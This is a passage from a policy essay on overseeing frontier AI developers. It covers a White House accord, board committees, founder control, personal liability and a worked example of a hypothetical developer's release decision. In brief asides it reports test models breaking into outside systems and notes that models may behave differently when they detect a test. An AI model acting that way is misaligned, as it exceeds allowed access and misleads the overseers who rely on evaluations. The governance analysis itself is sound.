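But the National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't prescribe how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It also doesn't define an independent auditor, specify an audit method or require anyone to publish the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the four layers are steps companies "should" take.

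Leaving publication unaddressed matters because developers have been reluctant to let auditors report freely. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and all of them scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

### How much the signatories had already promised

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* argues that the commitments appear to go little further than those the developers had already made. That is fair for outside evaluation, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently agreed to let external evaluators work inside the company, but less fair for the board committee. All six signatories were among the 12 companies in the earlier assessment, where they scored as follows.

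| Signatory | Internal audit | Board committee oversight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% or less |

Four of the six companies had promised almost nothing about a board committee in their safety policies, and none had promised much about internal audit, so the accord will have added something if they keep their word. But they could do so with very little effort, because the accord lets a company assign the subject to its existing audit committee, alongside accounts and tax.

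The Center for AI Safety thinks another clause, in which the companies agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, could turn out to be the most important. Dario Amodei has said that antitrust law could prevent developers from agreeing to slow down together, and four developers have already been sued for allegedly doing so. The president's signature might give the companies some legal protection for these meetings, although a court could easily rule otherwise.

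Supporters see the accord as a reasonable compromise. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. The National Law Review argues more convincingly that requiring working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The accord, which Zuckerberg called a start, leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

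It was also a change of direction for the administration. Eastland reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and that officials distrusted many of the groups best suited to do them, because those groups had ties to effective altruism. That history could affect whom the companies hire, since the auditor with the most experience of testing dangerous models might not be acceptable to the White House.

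Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Pascal's view fits the older cases fairly well, especially the FAA's production cap at Boeing. But Congress had passed no such rule for AI, and a voluntary committee can start work sooner than a regulator that would first have to be set up.

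### The dates

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies. CNA (2026) reports the milestones from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

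The committee therefore comes last and has the weakest wording. If a company has no suitable committee, its managers will probably have chosen the auditor before the directors meant to oversee the audit have met. For company accounts, American law has the board's audit committee choose the auditor, because managers would rather hire someone agreeable.

A first meeting at the end of January also can't achieve much, because the auditor will have been in place for about a month and the standards it must audit against may be only days old. The committee will mostly be able to confirm that the team, the auditor and the standards exist. That is reasonable for a first meeting, but it becomes box-ticking if the second and third meetings do the same.

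A federal "Super Intelligence Force" may provide an early outside check. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that Trump announced the force on 4 October and that it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February, the day after the deadline for the committees to meet. The force could ask each company when its committee met, who attended and which problems the auditor had raised.

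### Independence from a founder with the votes

The accord calls for an "independent" committee, but one person or a small group often chooses the directors at the companies that signed it. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Google's two founders together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, its parent company, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% on most matters. Of the six signatories, only Nvidia and OpenAI have no founder or group of founders with a majority.

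A director can pass all the usual tests of independence and still owe her seat to one shareholder's votes. Suppose an auditor tells a committee of three such directors in January that a new model keeps breaking into outside systems. The directors want to delay its release until the company fixes it, but the founder, who is also chief executive and has 60% of the votes, doesn't. If the annual meeting is in May, he can replace them within four months. He may never need to threaten this, because the directors already know he has the votes.

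The directors might delay the model anyway. A founder who removed three directors for raising a safety problem would have to justify that to customers, staff and probably a judge, and some founders would welcome the advice. But the committee's independence would then depend on the founder's self-restraint or fear of embarrassment, which is odd because the committee is meant to restrain him.

The FTC order that Meta was forced to accept limits the removal of members of Facebook's privacy committee, but the accord has no equivalent protection for directors who oversee dangerous models.

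Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos propose a higher standard in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). Both sit on the Oversight Board, a separate body that Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post. They argue that overseers need the power to make binding decisions, funding that the company can't take back and control over their own membership. They also want overseers to publish their decisions and the company to respond publicly to non-binding recommendations.

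They are describing a body much like their own, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. Deciding whether a post should come down is also much easier than deciding whether a model is safe. A board committee can't control its own membership as they want while shareholders elect the directors. But it could publish its decisions, and having to explain in public why it let a model go ahead would make it harder for the committee to give in quietly to a founder.

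## Which parts of these models transfer to frontier AI developers

The committees in the White House accord look much like the safety committees of older industries. But in those industries, the roles that had some visible effect usually had support from outside the company. For example, Meta's assessor could take its findings to a regulator. How much outside support AI developers have depends partly on the kind of harm a role is meant to prevent.

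### Two kinds of harm

Harm to a chatbot's users is similar to mis-selling by a bank or poor care on a maternity ward. It is common enough to count, and the people harmed are customers who can complain. Suppose trained reviewers at a developer grade 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with distressed users every month. If the share of bad answers rises from 2% to 3%, the reviewers will find about 150 where they used to find 100, which is too big a jump to put down to chance. A director could ask about it at the next meeting. (A bad answer is not the same as an injury, but a bank's complaint figures are an imperfect measure too.)

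A catastrophe, such as an attack on a power grid with a model's help, would mostly hurt people who have never used the product. That makes it more like a refinery explosion or an air crash. But the refining and aviation industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from them. There are also very few developers. If ten companies each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, together they would cause about one a decade, which is too few to show whether a board committee had halved the risk.

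*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's reasons and could change their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities in AI systems would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The percentages deserve little weight. The paper cautions that they are beliefs, not measured frequencies, and the panel put all 24 risks above 5% even with sensible precautions, which suggests that some experts were reluctant to give very low numbers. The panel's other main finding is more solid. The experts judged developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public most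 exposed to them.

Directors can at least count near misses. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. A committee could ask every month how many tests ran without monitoring and how often a model got past its restrictions. These figures are the nearest equivalent to a refinery's counts of leaks and overdue inspections.

### What the older roles relied on

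British regulators approve senior bankers before they start and can ban them afterwards. No government appears to do the same for senior staff at AI developers, although the American government has begun to control the developers' models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that the Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 over security fears, and calls the government's nominally voluntary testing programme a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the programme similarly and objects that Congress never explicitly authorised it. ARI (2026), an American policy group, adds that the criteria for blocking a model are unspecified.

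A government that can block a model has more power than any board role in the older industries. But blocking a release doesn't establish who inside the company should have acted sooner, and it comes too late to prevent harm during testing. An executive also can't take reasonable steps to meet unpublished criteria.

Approving senior safety staff would be a fairly small job for a regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American companies at the frontier. If each had ten people in such posts, the regulator would have at most 100 to approve, far fewer than the PRA handles in a year. Finding officials who could judge the candidates would be harder. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Britain's AI Security Institute to become a regulator that licenses developers, and a licence could require developers to have approved people in named posts.

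The reasonable steps test also needs some agreement about what a competent person would do. A bank's operations chief can look to decades of outsourcing practice, but AI developers have published much less to draw on. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and their policies often use words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Several companies judge their risk against their competitors'. If a regulator did the same, the standard would fall whenever the whole industry took fewer precautions.

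The same assessment suggests a better starting point, which is the best practice already found among the 12 developers. A developer that adopted all of it would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. An executive could hardly call a precaution unreasonable when a competitor has already promised it. ARI would go further and hold every developer's framework to federal minimum standards. But much of the detail such standards need has not been worked out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation and found that it specified the plan to override state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would do the assessing.

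Outside reviewers need access to unreleased models and internal records. Developers have good reason to be careful about granting it, because someone who steals a model can use it without the safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests precautions such as giving auditors different levels of access or having them work in a secured environment. It also notes that outside checks mostly cover particular models, with little evidence that anyone verifies whether a company obeys its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent party review this compliance.

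The older roles could also draw on complaints. ChatGPT's users can complain or sue, as Adam Raine's parents did, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that gaps between British regulators leave some people harmed by AI without redress, and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems. Victims of a catastrophe would be worse placed, because they would have no contract with the developer and might never learn what the model did wrong. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. That would help them afterwards, but complaints about a catastrophe would come too late to warn a director.

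A board role for user harm could borrow much from the finance model once a regulator existed, but one for catastrophic risk would have to rely much more on near misses and outside tests.

### Three jobs around the board

The most developed proposal is *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), by Jonas Schuett of the research centre GovAI. It addresses directors' dependence on managers for information. The teams that build and sell models would manage the risks in their own work. A chief risk officer would help and challenge those teams and tell the board how large the risks are. An internal audit team, independent of management, would tell the board how far to trust the risk officer's reports. A board risk committee could receive reports from both the risk officer and the audit team.

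If the risk officer reported that a model had passed its safety tests, the auditors could check that claim. They might find that the people who built the model had also run the tests, or that nobody had tested for a particular danger. Staff could also take concerns to the auditors without going through their managers. Schuett cites research linking internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger financial controls, but this is only indirect evidence that it would help with dangerous models. He accepts that managers can capture an audit team, and he argues that developers will eventually need regulation because voluntary adoption isn't enough.

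According to Gomez and colleagues, checking a model's behaviour gives auditors the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive, delays releases and produces results that quickly go out of date. Checking committees and reporting lines is cheap and causes little friction. A company in a hurry will be tempted to choose the cheaper audit, and could pass it without anyone having checked how its models behave. Gomez and colleagues also estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three in a row.

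Experts favor these roles, though they favor outside tests more. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists to rate 50 practices for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Fifty-one replied, about half of them from AI developers.

| Practice | Agreed | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 98% | 51 |
| Internal audit team | 86% | 51 |
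| Board risk committee | 81% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 79% | 38 |

Schuett and colleagues' survey described the practices in general terms and didn't ask for reasons, so it was easy to agree. They also think their sample leaned towards people they knew. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues later surveyed 76 experts, only 8% of them from industry, for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Between 59% and 79%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that "risk-focused governance structures" would reduce it effectively. That phrase covered risk committees, risk officers, ethics boards and internal audit, so it's unclear which the experts had in mind. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, so their answers are poor evidence for voluntary roles.

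### Personal liability and a duty to users

The British debate about the Senior Managers Regime and AI has mostly concerned banks that use AI. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, regulators considered creating a separate prescribed responsibility for AI but decided against it. That makes sense for a bank, where AI is one tool among many and existing managers can answer for it. But a developer's important decisions include when to test a model, what safeguards to give it and whether to release it, and a regime for developers would need to assign each of those decisions to a person.

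There also doesn't seem to be a detailed proposal for a duty of care to chatbot users with a director responsible for it, though its parts exist separately. The Consumer Duty defines good outcomes for customers, and consumer groups wanted a named director to answer for those outcomes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm. Together, these would make a director at the developer accountable, and that director couldn't blame the companies that build apps on the developer's model.

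### The case against

Founder control is probably the most serious objection, and it applies to Schuett's auditors too, because they would report to a board the founder chose. A regulator could restrict the removal of directors, as the FTC did at Facebook. Another answer is to make the founder personally accountable by requiring a chief executive who overrules the safety executive to sign the decision and send it to the regulator. That wouldn't stop a reckless founder, but it would make clear who made the decision.

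Directors also depend on staff to understand the models. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), managers at British financial firms have made a similar complaint about AI, and the FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect them to have some understanding of the systems they answer for. Charlotte Hill of the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys (2026) says being accountable for AI is different from personally understanding every technical detail. That distinction works for an airline's chief executive, who isn't expected to design an engine and can rely on engineers who broadly agree about how to test one. AI models, however, may behave differently when they detect a test, which could mislead the experts as well as the director. Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't remove it.

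An article on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, lists the race between developers among the main reasons they underinvest in safety. The usual proposed remedy is rules that apply to every developer, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic partly agree. All three have called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that Dario Amodei wants unsafe models "blocked or reversed", as regulators can do with aircraft. Still, a national law can't slow down a competitor in another country.

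Schuett acknowledges that few people know both AI and auditing. He suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Because so few companies are at the frontier, the industry would need only dozens of such people, but regulators and outside evaluators would want to hire them too.

Finally, liability may stop people from writing things down. An engineer who knows that a lawyer could one day read her memo might raise her doubts by phone instead, and the board would lose the kind of record it most needs. This is a real danger, particularly where the regulator bears the burden of proof. A regulator could respond by requiring certain records, protecting the engineers who write them and treating a missing record as a breach. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation software and health care to propose fuller safety documentation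 for AI developers. Developers also have an advantage over BP here, because computers can log every test automatically, and a manager would find it much harder to explain deleting a log than not writing a memo.

### One release with ambiguous results

Suppose a regulator oversees a developer called Larkfield, which has 60 million weekly users. One of Larkfield's independent directors is accountable for harm to users. She works two days a week and receives figures directly from the team that reviews conversations. She can delay any release for 21 days. After that, the board can overrule her, but it must send its reasons to the regulator.

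A separate executive is responsible for release safety. He runs neither research nor sales, and his bonus doesn't depend on launches. The regulator approved his appointment and can fine or ban him if he fails to take reasonable steps. He can refuse to release a model or to let staff test it. Only the chief executive can overrule him, and must do so in writing, with copies to the board and the regulator.

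Larkfield wants to release a new model on Monday. A competitor launched one last week, and each week of delay will cost $40 million. Two test results are unclear.

In 4,000 simulated conversations with distressed users, the new model gives 28 bad answers and the current model gives 20. A gap that large would turn up about one time in four even if the models were equally good, so the product team calls the result noise. The director calculates that if the gap is real, the new model would answer 180 more users badly in a given week, out of the roughly 90,000 Larkfield users who show signs of suicidal planning at the rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT. She delays the release and asks for a test ten times as large. Nine days later, the results are 270 bad answers from the new model and 190 from the current one, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. Engineers trace most of the extra failures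 to very long conversations, fix the problem and repeat the test. She lets the release go ahead on condition that she gets the same figures weekly from real conversations.

The other result concerns hacking. Larkfield's policy requires extra safeguards if a model can "reliably" break into a defended network, and the new model succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts. Staff say 15% isn't reliable. The executive points out that an attacker can keep trying, and that ten independent attempts at 15% would give about an 80% chance of at least one success. He asks an outside evaluator to repeat the test with a skilled hacker guiding the model, and it succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts. He therefore approves the chat version with filters that block hacking requests, once the evaluator has tried to get past them. He restricts the version that can run programs by itself to a few vetted customers.

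He could still be wrong, and someone might get around the filters a month later and shut down a hospital's computers. The regulator would then ask what he could reasonably have done. He would have a good defence, because he questioned a convenient reading of the policy and paid for an independent test. If he had accepted the staff's view of "reliably", he would have been in much the same position as Carlos Abarca at TSB.

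### Larkfield without a regulator

If there is no regulator, the director's power to delay comes from a board resolution that the board can repeal. Nobody outside the company receives the board's reasons for overruling her. If the chief executive cuts the review team's budget, the larger test might take two months, and her 21 days will run out before it is finished. She can resign and explain why in public, but only once. Lawsuits by harmed users would give the company some reason to listen to her, since her warning could become evidence against it.

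The executive's position changes more, because his incentives reverse. A regulator could fine or ban him for approving a model carelessly. Without a regulator, only the chief executive can punish him, and the chief executive is losing $40 million a week. The executive's easiest way to keep his job is then to agree that the 15% figure isn't reliable.

Courts could replace some of that pressure by making the company pay for a catastrophe, as the Future of Life Institute proposes. But the Lawfare article also lists the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. If Larkfield is worth $50 billion and its model causes $400 billion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $50 billion, and the victims or taxpayers bear the rest. The article proposes that developers share residual liability. That might give Larkfield's competitors a reason to care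 how it tests its models, but the executive would still answer only to his boss.
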